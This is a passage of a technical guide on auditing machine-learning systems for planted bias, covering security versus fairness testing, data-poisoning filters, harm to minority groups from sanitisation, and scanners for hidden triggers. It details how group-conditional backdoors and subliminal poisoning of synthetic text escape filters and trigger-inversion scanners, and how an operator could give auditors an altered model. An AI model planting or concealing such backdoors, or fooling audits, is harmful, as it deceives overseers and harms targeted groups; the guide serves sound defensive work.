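The attack relies only on what the filter had already learned, which Cerreta and Costa call a latent bias, so there is no tampering to find. In all 12 of their searches on race, the winning pattern made the filter label white faces as unsafe. They take this as a hint, but not proof, that the training data was skewed. But in their other experiment, the same method made a program trained only on handwritten digits tell the letter A from B with 96% accuracy, and that program had no demographic bias to exploit. The face results therefore show that the filter responds to features associated with race, but not that it treats unaltered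 photographs of Black and white people differently.

The search can leave a trace in the service's records, since it may send up to 26 million images, many of them nearly identical. The owner could limit or flag such traffic, though Cerreta and Costa did not test that defence. An attacker who can download the filter and run the search privately would leave no such record.

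## Planning a test: what security testing and fairness testing each cover

A bank that wants to check its loan assistant for planted bias can hire security testers, fairness testers or both. Some planted bias would show up in either kind of test, but a backdoor that harms only one group can go undetected in both.

### How the two tests differ

| | Security test | Fairness test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone make the system misbehave, or has someone already done so? | Does the system treat groups unequally? |
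| Assumed cause | An adversary | Usually none, beyond data and design |
| Inputs | Hostile or altered inputs, suspected triggers | Ordinary cases, or matched cases that differ in group |
| Access | Anything from queries to data, weights and code | Often only outputs, plus each person's group |
| Measure of failure | Attack success rate, or an unexplained change to a file | A gap between groups above some limit |
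| Usual testers | Security engineers and hired attackers | Data scientists, auditors and compliance staff |

What testers report depends partly on what they think caused the bias. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, leaves out failures caused by design flaws when no attacker is involved. A security tester who keeps to that scope could notice that a lending model refuses women more often than men, find no sign of tampering, and leave the difference out of the report.

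Google's *Product Fairness Testing for Developers* defines algorithmic unfairness by its effect, as unjust or prejudicial treatment related to characteristics such as race, income or gender. A tester using this definition would report planted bias as unfairness but have no particular reason to look for an attacker.

### The same methods, used on different things

Security testers and fairness testers both send pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. A fairness tester might submit the same loan application under a man's name and a woman's, while a security tester might submit it with and without a suspected trigger. Both also search for worst cases. Google describes fairness testing as using carefully chosen inputs that may produce undesirable outputs, which would also describe red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both kinds of tester also need to test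 small subgroups separately.

Unfortunately, each test usually holds constant what the other varies. The loan example from the start had the following approval rates.

| | Without trigger | With trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Second group | 45% | 5% | −40 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 55 points | +40 points |

A fairness test on ordinary applications measures only the 15-point gap. If a security test adds the trigger to every application and checks the overall approval rate, the result depends on each group's share of the sample. If the second group makes up half of the applicants, the rate falls from 52.5% to 32.5%. If it makes up 5%, the rate falls only from 59.25% to 57.25%, which a tester could dismiss as minor.

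To measure the harm properly, the tester needs all four combinations of group and trigger. If A(g, t) is the approval rate for group g, with t = 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, then

extra gap = [A(1, 1) − A(2, 1)] − [A(1, 0) − A(2, 0)] = 55 − 15 = 40 points

Subtracting the ordinary gap keeps the tester from blaming the trigger for a difference that was there anyway.

The number of queries such a test needs depends on how many triggers the tester wants to try. With 200 applications, two groups and 50 suspected triggers, it takes 200 × 2 × 51 = 20,400 queries, counting the version with no trigger, which is practical for most models. Trying every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary would take about 20 million queries, and those words form about 1.25 billion pairs. A tester can't find an unknown trigger by trying every possibility, so it makes sense to start with features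 that an attacker could plausibly get into real inputs.

### Which test should find which bias

| Kind of bias | Example | Test that should find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, visible on clean inputs | A lending model that learned from past discrimination | Fairness test |
| Planted, visible on clean inputs | False loan records that turn a model against women | Fairness test for the gap, security checks for the cause |
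| Ordinary, visible only with a certain feature | Assertive job adverts that lower a model's scores for women | Fairness test, if it varies the wording |
| Planted, visible only with a trigger | A comment filter that passes abuse of one religious group when a phrase is present | Neither alone: a search for triggers, then a group comparison using them |

Organisations can easily mishandle planted bias that is visible on clean inputs. A fairness tester finds the bias, and the developer adjusts the model to correct it without investigating its cause. If the attacker still has access to the training data, the bias may return the next time the model is trained.

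Whether a test set contains triggered inputs also depends on which cases the tester chooses. If the trigger is a feature that appears in one of every 1,000 real applications, a random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing it, and one odd decision would hardly change the average. A tester is more likely to hit a topic trigger, like the one in Yan and colleagues' attack, by chance.

### What to ask for

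The threat model determines what a tester should request.

| Possible attacker | What to request | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Training records with their sources and dates | Whether records from one source favour or harm a group |
| Participant in federated learning | Each participant's updates to the shared model | Whether the group gap widens after one participant's updates |
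| Insider | Change logs for labels, training code, instructions and documents | Changes that nobody reviewed |
| Supplier of a model or synthetic data | The original files, earlier versions and the name of any teacher model | Group gaps before and after the customer's own fine-tuning |
| Deploying organisation | The live system, its full instructions and records of real decisions | Whether the live system behaves like the copy supplied for testing |

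How the organisation trained its model helps narrow the list. Cinà and colleagues distinguish training from scratch on collected data, fine-tuning a downloaded model, and handing the whole job to a contractor. In the kind of fine-tuning they describe, the customer trains only the final part of the model, which sorts inputs into classes, and leaves the rest unchanged. Anything the supplier planted in the unchanged part therefore remains, although the new final part may respond to it differently.

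Requests to insiders and contractors should cover the training code and the model's architecture as well as the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors built into a model's architecture, and an attack that lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating the random choices made during training. A tester who examined only the training records would miss both.

A tester can check a downloaded file by calculating its checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one the publisher posted. A match is good evidence that nobody changed the file after the publisher posted the checksum, but it offers no protection if the publisher was the attacker.

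A deploying organisation can also manipulate the audit. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists an attack that replaces one model with another so that a fairness measure changes while the predictions stay nearly the same. This could happen when decisions depend on a cut-off. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.50, and 20 of 100 women score 0.49. Adding 0.02 to those 20 scores hardly changes the model's predictions, but it raises the women's approval rate by 20 percentage points. The lender could give auditors the altered model and keep using the original.

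Choosing the test data is another way to manipulate the result. Baniecki and Biecek also describe attacks that leave a model unchanged and bias the sample of data used to explain its decisions. A fairness figure calculated from records that the organisation picked can be skewed in the same way. An outside tester should therefore bring independent test cases and, where the audit rules allow it, send some through the live service unannounced.

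### What each kind of access allows

A tester who can only query the model can compare groups, try suspected triggers and vary the wording of inputs. These checks reveal more when the service returns more detail with each answer. For example, if a lending service returns only "approve" or "refuse" and uses a 50% cut-off, the tester can't see an applicant's estimated chance of repayment fall from 90% to 60%, because both lead to approval. The tester could see the fall if the service returned probabilities.

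A tester with access to the training data can count records by group, label and source, and look for suspicious clusters. Automatic filters need care because they can throw out genuine records from small groups. A tester who also has the training code can train a second model without a suspect source and compare the gaps between groups in the two models. None of these checks would reveal changes that someone made to the model after training.

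A tester with access to the weights can compare them with the original file, scan for hidden triggers, and run as many queries as the computing budget permits without the operator watching. But scanners have missed most group-conditional backdoors in published tests, and some need a lot of computation. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe trains a program to recognise backdoored models, but it needs thousands of practice models first. They also cite a proof that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A scan of the weights also can't find a biased system prompt or a poisoned document.

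### The order of work

For a finished system, a sensible order puts cheap checks first and preserves evidence before anyone starts repairs.

1. Save copies of the model file, instructions, retrieved documents and serving software, with checksums and dates.
2. Compare the copies with the originals and the change logs. A difference may be innocent, but it gives the tester something definite to investigate.
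3. Compare groups on clean inputs, using the live system.
4. Check the training data, beginning with any group or source that the comparison has made suspicious.
5. Scan the weights for hidden triggers.
6. Repeat the group comparison with each trigger that the scan or the threat model suggests.
7. Look for the cause of any gap before changing the model.

A tester with only query access can compare the model's answers across groups, both on clean inputs and on inputs with suspected triggers, and should save every answer with its date. A tester who also has the data but not the weights can do everything except the scan and the comparison of model files. A tester with full access can do all seven steps. A clean result at one step isn't a good reason to skip the others.

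Practical DevSecOps, a training company, advises developers who train their own models to test for both poisoning and bias before training begins.

Testers should examine the version that people use. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which the full model appeared harmless but its compressed version was harmful. That research was not about bias between groups, but a bank that tested the full model and deployed the compressed one could miss planted bias in the same way.

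Test results also go out of date. In the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's email spam filter, attackers were able to poison the systems after release because the systems kept learning from new data. Microsoft withdrew Tay within about a day. A system that learns continuously needs regular group comparisons, and any system needs new ones after a change to its model, instructions or documents.

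### What official guidance asks for

NIST and OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security, both cover poisoning and fairness. Neither sets out one test that joins them.

The closest guidance comes from NIST. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new defence measure its effects on the different qualities of a trustworthy system together, because improving one quality can damage another. A model trained to resist attacks may become less accurate and less fair, and a model trained only for accuracy tends to be less fair and less resistant to attack. But this advice is about evaluating defences and doesn't cover how to search a particular model for planted bias.

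To defend against poisoning aimed at a subgroup, they suggest controlling access to the training data, removing suspicious records and keeping proof of where records came from. They call such attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They also consider how to connect work on attacks with work on other qualities an open problem. NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* names bias as a possible result of poisoning and lists ten precautions, among them tracking the origin of data, vetting suppliers, keeping old versions of datasets and watching for anomalous outputs. None of the ten involves comparing outcomes between groups. A model that refused slightly more women could easily stay within a general threshold for anomalies. Another of the precautions, letting the model retrieve documents to reduce invented answers, also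 gives an attacker another place to plant bias.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP published a new edition of its risk list on 4 August 2026. Data and model poisoning moved from fourth to fifth, and the entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning, according to the security company Invicti.

The separation is clearest in OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which has 32 tests in four groups. OWASP lists content bias among the application tests, dataset diversity among the data tests, poisoned training sets among the model tests, and fine-tuning poisoning and supply-chain tampering among the infrastructure tests. None of the 32 titles mentions planted bias. OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate handbook, covers fairness in the privacy chapter and security testing in its own chapter.

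Testing security and fairness separately is also different from testing them in combination. TrustLLM, a benchmark in Vassilev and colleagues' list of tools, covers six qualities of language models, including fairness and robustness. A model with a group-conditional backdoor could still do well on both if none of the fairness questions contained the trigger.

### One team or two?

The loan example is a good argument for merging the fairness and security teams. People responsible for both groups and triggers are more likely to test them in combination. A merged team is also more likely to notice when one repair undoes another. Chang and colleagues found that a fairness constraint can make a model easier to poison, and defences against attack can make a model less fair. A fairness team that tightens a constraint without telling the security team may create a weakness that neither team will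 test for.

But security testing and fairness testing call for different skills. Google describes fairness testing as qualitative and socio-technical, so it involves judgement about which outcomes harm people and why, as well as measurement. Fairness testers may want to discuss their methods openly with the people affected, while security testers may need to keep suspected triggers secret. Most unfairness is not caused by an attack, and a team run by security staff might lose interest in a gap between groups once it had ruled out an attacker. Separate teams also make it harder for one insider to suppress a finding.

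Keeping the fairness and security teams separate but giving them a shared set of test cases seems better than merging them fully. The fairness team can supply the groups and matched cases, the security team can supply the suspected triggers, and they can test the combinations together. Each team should repeat its tests after the other changes the model. They need to agree beforehand on who investigates a gap between groups that has no obvious cause. Otherwise, the fairness team may treat it as a data problem and the security team may never hear about it.

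## Checking the training data, and the cost to minority groups

A bank with access to its training file can start with simple checks on where the records came from and work up to statistical tests of the whole dataset. Some checks only flag records for review, while others lead to data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious records before or during training. Sanitisation can stop an attack, but it can also remove genuine records of the people the tester wants to protect.

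### Provenance and access records

Provenance records list who supplied each piece of data, who labelled it and who changed it later. A tester can sort the file by supplier, labeller and date, and look for a batch in which one group is labelled differently than in the rest of the file. If 40% of the women in a lender's file are recorded as defaulting, but the figure is 70% for the women in one supplier's records, those records are the ones to read first. An access log might show that one employee relabelled 50 women's loans in an afternoon.

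This check could uncover an outsider's false records or an insider's changes before anyone trains a model. It could also show that synthetic text came from an unvetted teacher model. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with tests of whole datasets and finished models, because filters did not reliably stop their hidden poison.

A batch can look odd without an attack, since one supplier's customers may really be poorer than another's. If the supplier is the attacker, the records of where the data came from will be accurate but won't show the tampering.

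### Label rates by group

In the naive Bayes example, the attacker's 200 false records widened the gap between the two groups' rates of positive labels from 20 points to about 33. A tester can find this change by comparing the file with a trusted sample of records that someone has verified independently and the attacker could not reach.

The sample has to be large enough to tell a real change from chance. With 100 verified people in each group, the standard error of the comparison is about 7 points, so a 13-point change could be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error is about 4 points, and a 13-point change is unlikely to be due to chance.

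This check suits attacks like the one by Chan and Tong, in which false labels match group membership. It is weaker against an attack on a narrow subgroup. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 women in a file defaulted, and an attacker adds 100 false records of defaults to a subgroup of 50 women. The default rate for all women rises only from 40% to 40.6%. If 10 of the 50 had defaulted, the subgroup's rate rises from 20% to 73%. A tester therefore needs rates for combinations such as sex, age and education, but a trusted sample of 400 women would contain only about two from a subgroup that small.

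Label rates also reveal little about a backdoor unless the tester compares records with and without a suspected trigger.

Some automatic detectors also rely on a trusted sample. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five such detectors all failed when less than 1% of the trusted sample was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than guessing. Comparing label rates is less sensitive to contamination, because one false record in 100 changes a rate by at most about one percentage point. *SAGE* proposes a detector that uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, which an organisation may already have from investigating earlier incidents.

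### Outlier filters

An outlier filter gives each record a score for how unusual it is and discards the highest scorers. The simplest score is the distance between a record x and the average record with the same label y:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μᵧ‖

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this general kind.

| Filter | Records it removes |
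|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | Those far from the average record with the same label |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the averages of the two labels |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on the whole file fits badly |
| Singular value decomposition | Those that depart from the file's main patterns of variation |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

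These filters could find crude planted bias, such as false applications with implausible combinations of income and savings. They stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, but not attacks designed to evade them. By adding 3% poisoned data, these newer attacks raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and aimed to raise overall error rather than harm one group. An attack on one group has to change fewer decisions, so it may be easier to hide, but these experiments don't show that.

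Even a filter that works removes many genuine records. If a file of 10,000 records contains 100 false ones and the filter discards the most unusual 5%, at least 400 of the 500 discarded records are genuine. *SAGE* describes this over-filtering as a general tendency of such methods.

### Filtering by subgroup

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, tested two filters, the nearest-neighbour filter (k-NN) and SEVER. SEVER trains a model, measures how each record affects its weights, and removes the records with the most unusual effects. The researchers trained models on the Adult census data with a fairness constraint that required similar true positive rates for men and women. Their attacker added 10% of false records, marked either all female or all male, to reduce either accuracy or fairness.

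Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates in percentage points.

| Defence | No attack | False records marked female | False records marked male |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1%, 3.8 | 76.8%, 4.4 | 79.3%, 19.7 |
| k-NN | 79.4%, 4.8 | 65.5%, 4.9 | 69.5%, 10.5 |
| SEVER | 81.2%, 3.1 | 77.3%, 5.8 | 77.2%, 5.7 |
| Filtering by subgroup | 81.1%, 4.1 | 80.3%, 5.0 | 80.8%, 4.8 |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the repeated figures for no defence and SEVER differed by at most one point.

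The k-NN filter reduced accuracy more than the attack did. Xu and colleagues describe both existing filters as greatly vulnerable, which seems too harsh a description of SEVER. SEVER lost about four points of accuracy under attack, but it also cut the widest gap from 19.7 points to 5.7.

Their own method, Robust Fair Classification, looks for outliers separately in each combination of group and label, such as women with high incomes. A false record may look ordinary among all high earners but unusual among female high earners. The method works in rounds:

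1. In each subgroup, find the direction in which the records vary most.
2. Mark the records farthest out at each end of that direction as two candidate sets for removal.
3. Retrain the model without each candidate set in turn, and test it on clean validation data.
4. Remove the set whose absence gives the best score, then start again.

The score is the accuracy minus three times any amount by which the gap exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, a model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.08 scores 0.80 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.71. A model with 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05 scores 0.79, so it ranks higher.

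Xu and colleagues also prove a condition under which false records get higher outlier scores, on average, than genuine ones. Suppose a subgroup's genuine records follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, and there are K genuine records for every false one. The condition is that the centre of the false records lies more than γσ from the genuine centre, where

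γ² = (K + 1)² / (K − 1)

With ten genuine records for each false one, γ² is 121/9, so the distance must exceed about 3.7 standard deviations. False records closer than that may go undetected, though Xu and colleagues argue that they would also influence the model less.

Poisoned records marked female cut an undefended model's accuracy to 68.6% at a 15% poisoning rate, while filtering by subgroup kept it at 80.0%. Poisoned records marked male widened the gap to 22.1 points without a defence, compared with 5.3 points after filtering. The results on COMPAS were much weaker. With three racial groups and 15% poison, accuracy under the researchers' three strongest attacks was 64.5% to 67.2% with the method and 63.0% to 66.5% without a defence. With the method, the gap was slightly above the 15-point limit under all three attacks, at 15.2 to 15.9 points. Without a defence, it ranged from 14.0 to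 19.8 points and exceeded the limit under two of the three.

The method requires a group label for each person and a clean validation set, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on linear models. A bank might meet these conditions for a simple lending model, but a company that trains a language model on web text would not.

### Content filters

For text, a tester can use a program that reads each example and flags harmful content, which could catch openly hostile answers about a religion or nationality. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that an AI judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stop standard poisoning attacks.

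Such filters are much weaker against bias carried by text on unrelated subjects. In tests by Cho and colleagues, two safety programs flagged no text for the planted stereotype. The researchers had already filtered those texts strictly, so the result shows that another content filter adds little afterwards, but not how the programs would do on unfiltered data.

Draganov and colleagues gave the defender far more help. They tested 11 defences, including an AI judge that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, and a model that rewrote every answer. They also trained a classifier on known poisoned examples, but it sorted clean data and four kinds of poison with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the defences reliably stopped the hidden sentiment from reaching the trained model.

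Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, likewise conclude that standard audits of training text would miss such a signal. They found that the weight changes the data would cause in a model were correlated with the pattern used to bias the teacher. A better check might use this correlation.

### Statistical screening of a whole dataset

A bias too faint to see in one example may still show up in the average of thousands. Cho and colleagues' screening test measures whether a dataset becomes more probable when a model receives the suspected stereotype as an instruction. For a request p, a response r and a stereotype s, they calculate

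w = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

and average it over the dataset. They then repeat the calculation with 20 harmless sentences of the same grammatical form. For "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous", one of these controls is "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". The test flags the dataset if the stereotype's average is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the controls. For example, if the controls average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a stereotype that scores 0.19 is 4.5 standard deviations above them.

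| Planted stereotype | Biased creative writing flagged | Biased code flagged | Neutral writing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Black people are more athletic than intelligent | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Poor people are lazy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Men are better leaders | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

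The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and no neutral ones. Cho and colleagues say that it detects stronger biases more easily, which would mean that the datasets it misses are less harmful. Their figures only partly support this, because a dataset that passes the test can do more damage than one it flags. For the OLMo model, creative writing with the leadership stereotype raised the bias score by 22.3 points but scored only 1.2 on the screening test, while writing with the racial stereotype raised the bias score by 8.9 points and scored 6.2.

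The absence of false alarms also calls for some caution, because the neutral writing came from teachers that had no stereotype and still had their normal safety training. The test might flag data from a teacher whose safety training had been weakened, even if that teacher had no stereotype. Cho and colleagues did not check this.

A tester must name the stereotype in advance, and the threshold allows a false alarm rate of up to 0.5% for each stereotype tested. If the tests were independent, screening a clean dataset for 50 stereotypes could produce at least one false alarm about 22% of the time. The tester also needs the model that generated the data. When a different model did the scoring, neutral datasets scored as high as 6.15, well above the threshold. Someone who buys synthetic data may not know which model generated it.

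Two newer methods don't require the tester to name the bias. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and subtract the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt. They average the differences and list the 20 words from a large vocabulary that are closest to that average. For data biased towards Catholicism, the words included "spirituality" and "dignity".

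With a clean version of the teacher for comparison, the list contained a word related to the true topic for 97% of datasets and wrongly pointed to another topic in 7% of comparisons. When the teacher was unknown, these figures were 57% and 11%. The method identifies a topic but not whether the data favours or disparages it. Every example in the test datasets was poisoned, so a bias in only part of a dataset would probably be harder to find.

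In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same model on each of several datasets from one teacher model and look for a weight change that is nearly identical every time. For example, three datasets might change a useful skill by 10, 2 and 6 units, and a hidden trait by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The skill has the larger average change, but dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives about 0.6 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

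The tester then exaggerates this change in the model and reads what the model writes. The method recovered hidden preferences for animals, but Egan and colleagues did not try it on social bias. The method always returns some direction of change, so a direction is not evidence of bias until the tester has seen how it affects the model's output.

### Why filters remove small groups

Many outlier filters remove records that are hard for a model to learn. False records are hard to learn because they contradict genuine ones. Genuine records from a small group can also be hard to learn, because the training data contains few similar records.

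In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the harm that filtering training data does to minority groups. They trained models to recognise blond hair using 162,770 celebrity photographs from CelebA, of which 0.9% show blond men. After poisoning the data with a backdoor, they applied EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes images whose effect on the model's weights is unlike that of other images. They then repeated the test without letting the filter remove any images of blond men.

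With a tenth of the collection, worst-group accuracy was 41% with the normal filter and 55% with blond men protected. The attack success rate was below 1% in both cases, so the protection did not help the attacker. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases, so measuring it would not have revealed the harm.

The cost was smaller when the researchers used more of the collection.

| Share of CelebA used | Worst-group accuracy, normal filter | Worst-group accuracy, blond men protected | Difference (points) |
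|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.5% | 54.8% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 43.1% | 52.3% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 46.4% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 43.6% | 45.9% | 2.3 |

With the full collection, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test with another attack, ordinary training on the full collection without a filter gave a worst-group accuracy of 41% to 47%. The model was therefore already poor at recognising blond men, and the 14-point loss is closer to the worst case than to a typical loss.

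The problem also appeared in a dataset of birds photographed on land or water, where the filter lowered the smallest group's score by 3 to 7 points. Neither dataset involves discrimination in decisions like lending, but the mechanism depends on a group's size and difficulty, regardless of who belongs to it.

In federated learning, the corresponding defences limit unusual updates from participants instead of removing records. One defence, which takes the median of the participants' updates, lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points but barely changed overall accuracy. Two others lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 to 55 points and overall accuracy by 11 to 19 points, though results varied widely between runs.

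### Why boosting small groups can help an attacker

Developers sometimes try to help small groups by giving hard records more weight. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, collects the records the model gets wrong, and repeats them many times in a second round of training. It can be used on data without group labels.

In the main experiments, this method and a similar one called GEORGE selected 98% to 100% of the poisoned images and 93% to 97% of the smallest group's images. In the CelebA test, Just Train Twice selected nearly all the poisoned images, along with 97% of the images of blond men and 10% of the remaining images, and used each selected image 50 times. By these figures, the poison's share of the training data grew from 1% to about 7.5%.

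The attack success rate in that test was 97.7%, but it fell to 0.3% when the researchers prevented the method from boosting the poisoned images. An attacker who knew nothing about the groups still succeeded 91% to 97% of the time. In the bird dataset, boosting raised the success rate of the same kind of attack from 0.5% to 20.4%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that select records by loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to a record's label. They consider two labels and two types of person. All genuine records have correct labels, and the attacker flips the labels of the group that the model finds easiest. If the model gives that group's correct label an average probability of 0.95, it gives the flipped labels an average of only 0.05. If false records are too few to change which group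 is easiest and no two groups tie, the flipped records have a lower average than any genuine group.

To extend this from averages to individual records, they assume that the probabilities for genuine and false records are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ. Let μ_c be the average for a genuine group and μ_p the average for the false records. If

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

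then a genuine record has a lower loss than a false one with probability greater than 1 − ε. For a small group with an average of 0.50, false records with an average of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, σ can be at most about 0.05. Probabilities in real models may well vary more than that.

The theorem means that a method that boosts every record above some level of difficulty will boost the poisoned records along with the small group's. It may still be possible to tell the two apart. If poisoned records are nearly always harder than genuine ones, a developer could in principle boost the moderately hard records and remove the hardest, but would need to know what level of difficulty to use as the cutoff.

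The researchers had difficulty combining filtering and boosting. They used EPIc to mark likely poison in the bird dataset, then stopped Just Train Twice from boosting the marked images. Reducing the attack success rate to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. Marking fewer images preserved accuracy for the small group but allowed the attack to succeed. A filter that marked only poison would have achieved worst-group accuracy above 80% with almost no successful attacks.

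They suggest that a trusted sample with enough people from every group might help a filter distinguish rare records from false ones, but they did not test this. A random sample would not be enough, since 100 randomly chosen CelebA images have about a 40% chance of including no blond men.

### What to log when a filter removes records

A tester should record how many records each filter removes from each group, broken down by outcome. Suppose a lender's file has 10,000 records, 60% of both the larger and the smaller group repaid their loans, and a filter removes 500 records.

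| Group and outcome | Before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, repaid | 5,400 | 150 | 2.8% |
| Larger group, defaulted | 3,600 | 150 | 4.2% |
| Smaller group, repaid | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Smaller group, defaulted | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The filter removes only 5% of records overall, but the repayment rate in the filtered file is 60.3% for the larger group and 52.5% for the smaller one. If the removed records were genuine, the filter has created a gap of almost 8 points that a model could learn.

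The removal rates alone don't show whether that happened, because an attacker might have added false repayments to the smaller group. The tester should check a random sample of the 180 records against the original loan documents. If most are genuine, the filter needs a different threshold or a separate one for each subgroup. If the file doesn't record group membership, the tester can calculate removal rates for a sample of people whose group is known.

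The log should also include the filter's settings, the date, and worst-group accuracy for models trained with and without the removals. The tester should keep the removed records, since they may be evidence of an attack and the bank may need to restore the genuine ones.

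## Scanning a finished model for hidden triggers

A bank that downloads a lending model usually gets the weights without the training data, so it can't check the data for poisoned records. It can still scan the model for a backdoor. Some scanners search for an input pattern that forces a particular answer, and others look for unusual activity inside the model.

### How trigger inversion works

Trigger inversion starts from an answer that an attacker might want and works back to a pattern that would produce it. For a comment filter, the steps are:

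1. The tester collects some ordinary comments with known labels. Xue and colleagues used 20 for each label.
2. The tester picks a possible target answer, such as "harmless", and takes the comments that should get the other answer.
3. A program searches for one short string that makes the model call as many of these comments as possible harmless.
4. The program repeats the search for each of the other answers.
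5. The tester flags the model if one answer is unusually easy to force.

For a candidate string τ and a target answer t, the search tries to raise

success(τ, t) = (1/n) Σ 𝟙[f(xᵢ ⊕ τ) = t]

over the n comments. In practice, the program works with the model's probabilities, which rise gradually as a candidate improves. It can't try every string, so it uses the weights to decide which candidates to test.

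Some words push a model towards an answer even when no one has tampered with it. Any competent model treats "superb" as a sign that a film review is positive, and a search for triggers would find that word before it found a planted trigger. Scanners therefore blacklist such words. But *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) warns that a blacklist that is too long can remove words from the real trigger. A trigger made of ordinary words about a group seems especially likely to be missed for this reason.

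The last step needs something to compare with. The method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* compares each possible answer with the others, and if there are many, it can calculate how likely the most extreme result is to occur by chance. A lending model that only approves or refuses has just two answers, so the tester has almost nothing to compare. Clean models of the same kind would help, but a customer may not have any.

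### Looking for unusual internal activity

The main alternative is to examine the activations that pass between a model's layers. Das and colleagues describe several such methods, which typically assume that a backdoor causes detectable irregularities. One, CROW, relies on the observation that activations change steadily from layer to layer for clean inputs but fluctuate for triggered ones. Another, BEEAR, looks for a shift in the numbers that represent a text. Both methods then repair the model.

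A tester can use these methods without guessing the attacker's preferred answer. But a difference between clean and triggered inputs is visible only when the model receives a triggered one, and the tester's ordinary comments may not include any. If they don't, the methods can detect the backdoor only if it leaves some trace in the model's response to clean inputs.

### Why a trigger for one group escapes

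Trigger inversion assumes that a single pattern pushes nearly every input towards the same answer. A group-conditional backdoor breaks this assumption because its training data included comments about other groups that contained the trigger but had correct labels.

Suppose a tester has 20 toxic comments, two about the target group. At the success rates Xue and colleagues measured, an ordinary trigger would make the model call about all 20 harmless. The group-conditional trigger would work on 91% of comments about the group and 22% of the others, or about six in all. The true number would probably be lower, because those rates include comments that were harmless anyway. A search that scores strings by how many comments they make the model misclassify is unlikely to rank the real trigger above an accidental string that also works on six.

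The same condition affects methods that examine activations. Xue and colleagues say older detectors assume "linear separability", meaning roughly that a straight boundary can divide triggered inputs from clean ones, and that their attack undermines this separability. With their backdoor, the same trigger leads to a wrong answer for some inputs and the right answer for others.

A topic trigger causes further problems because there is no added string to recover and, if the attacker wants a hostile tone, no single answer to work back from. Das and colleagues hypothesized that topic triggers produce more diffuse internal activity than word triggers.

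### How many discriminatory backdoors the scanners found

Xue and colleagues tested two inversion programs from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, on RoBERTa models trained on the Jigsaw comments. They made 50 clean models and 50 backdoored ones for each of three attacks.

| Backdoor | PICCOLO: found | PICCOLO: false alarms | PICCOLO: models classified correctly | DBS: found | DBS: false alarms | DBS: models classified correctly |
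|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, all groups | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 97% | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 99% |
| Sentence structure, all groups | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 94% | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 96% |
| Group-conditional | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 54% | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 58% |

A scanner that called every model clean would have been right 50% of the time, and PICCOLO did hardly better on the group-conditional backdoor. Six of the eight models it flagged were backdoored, but flagging eight at random would do at least that well about 13% of the time. DBS did detect a difference, since nine of the ten models it flagged were backdoored, and random flagging would match that less than 1% of the time.

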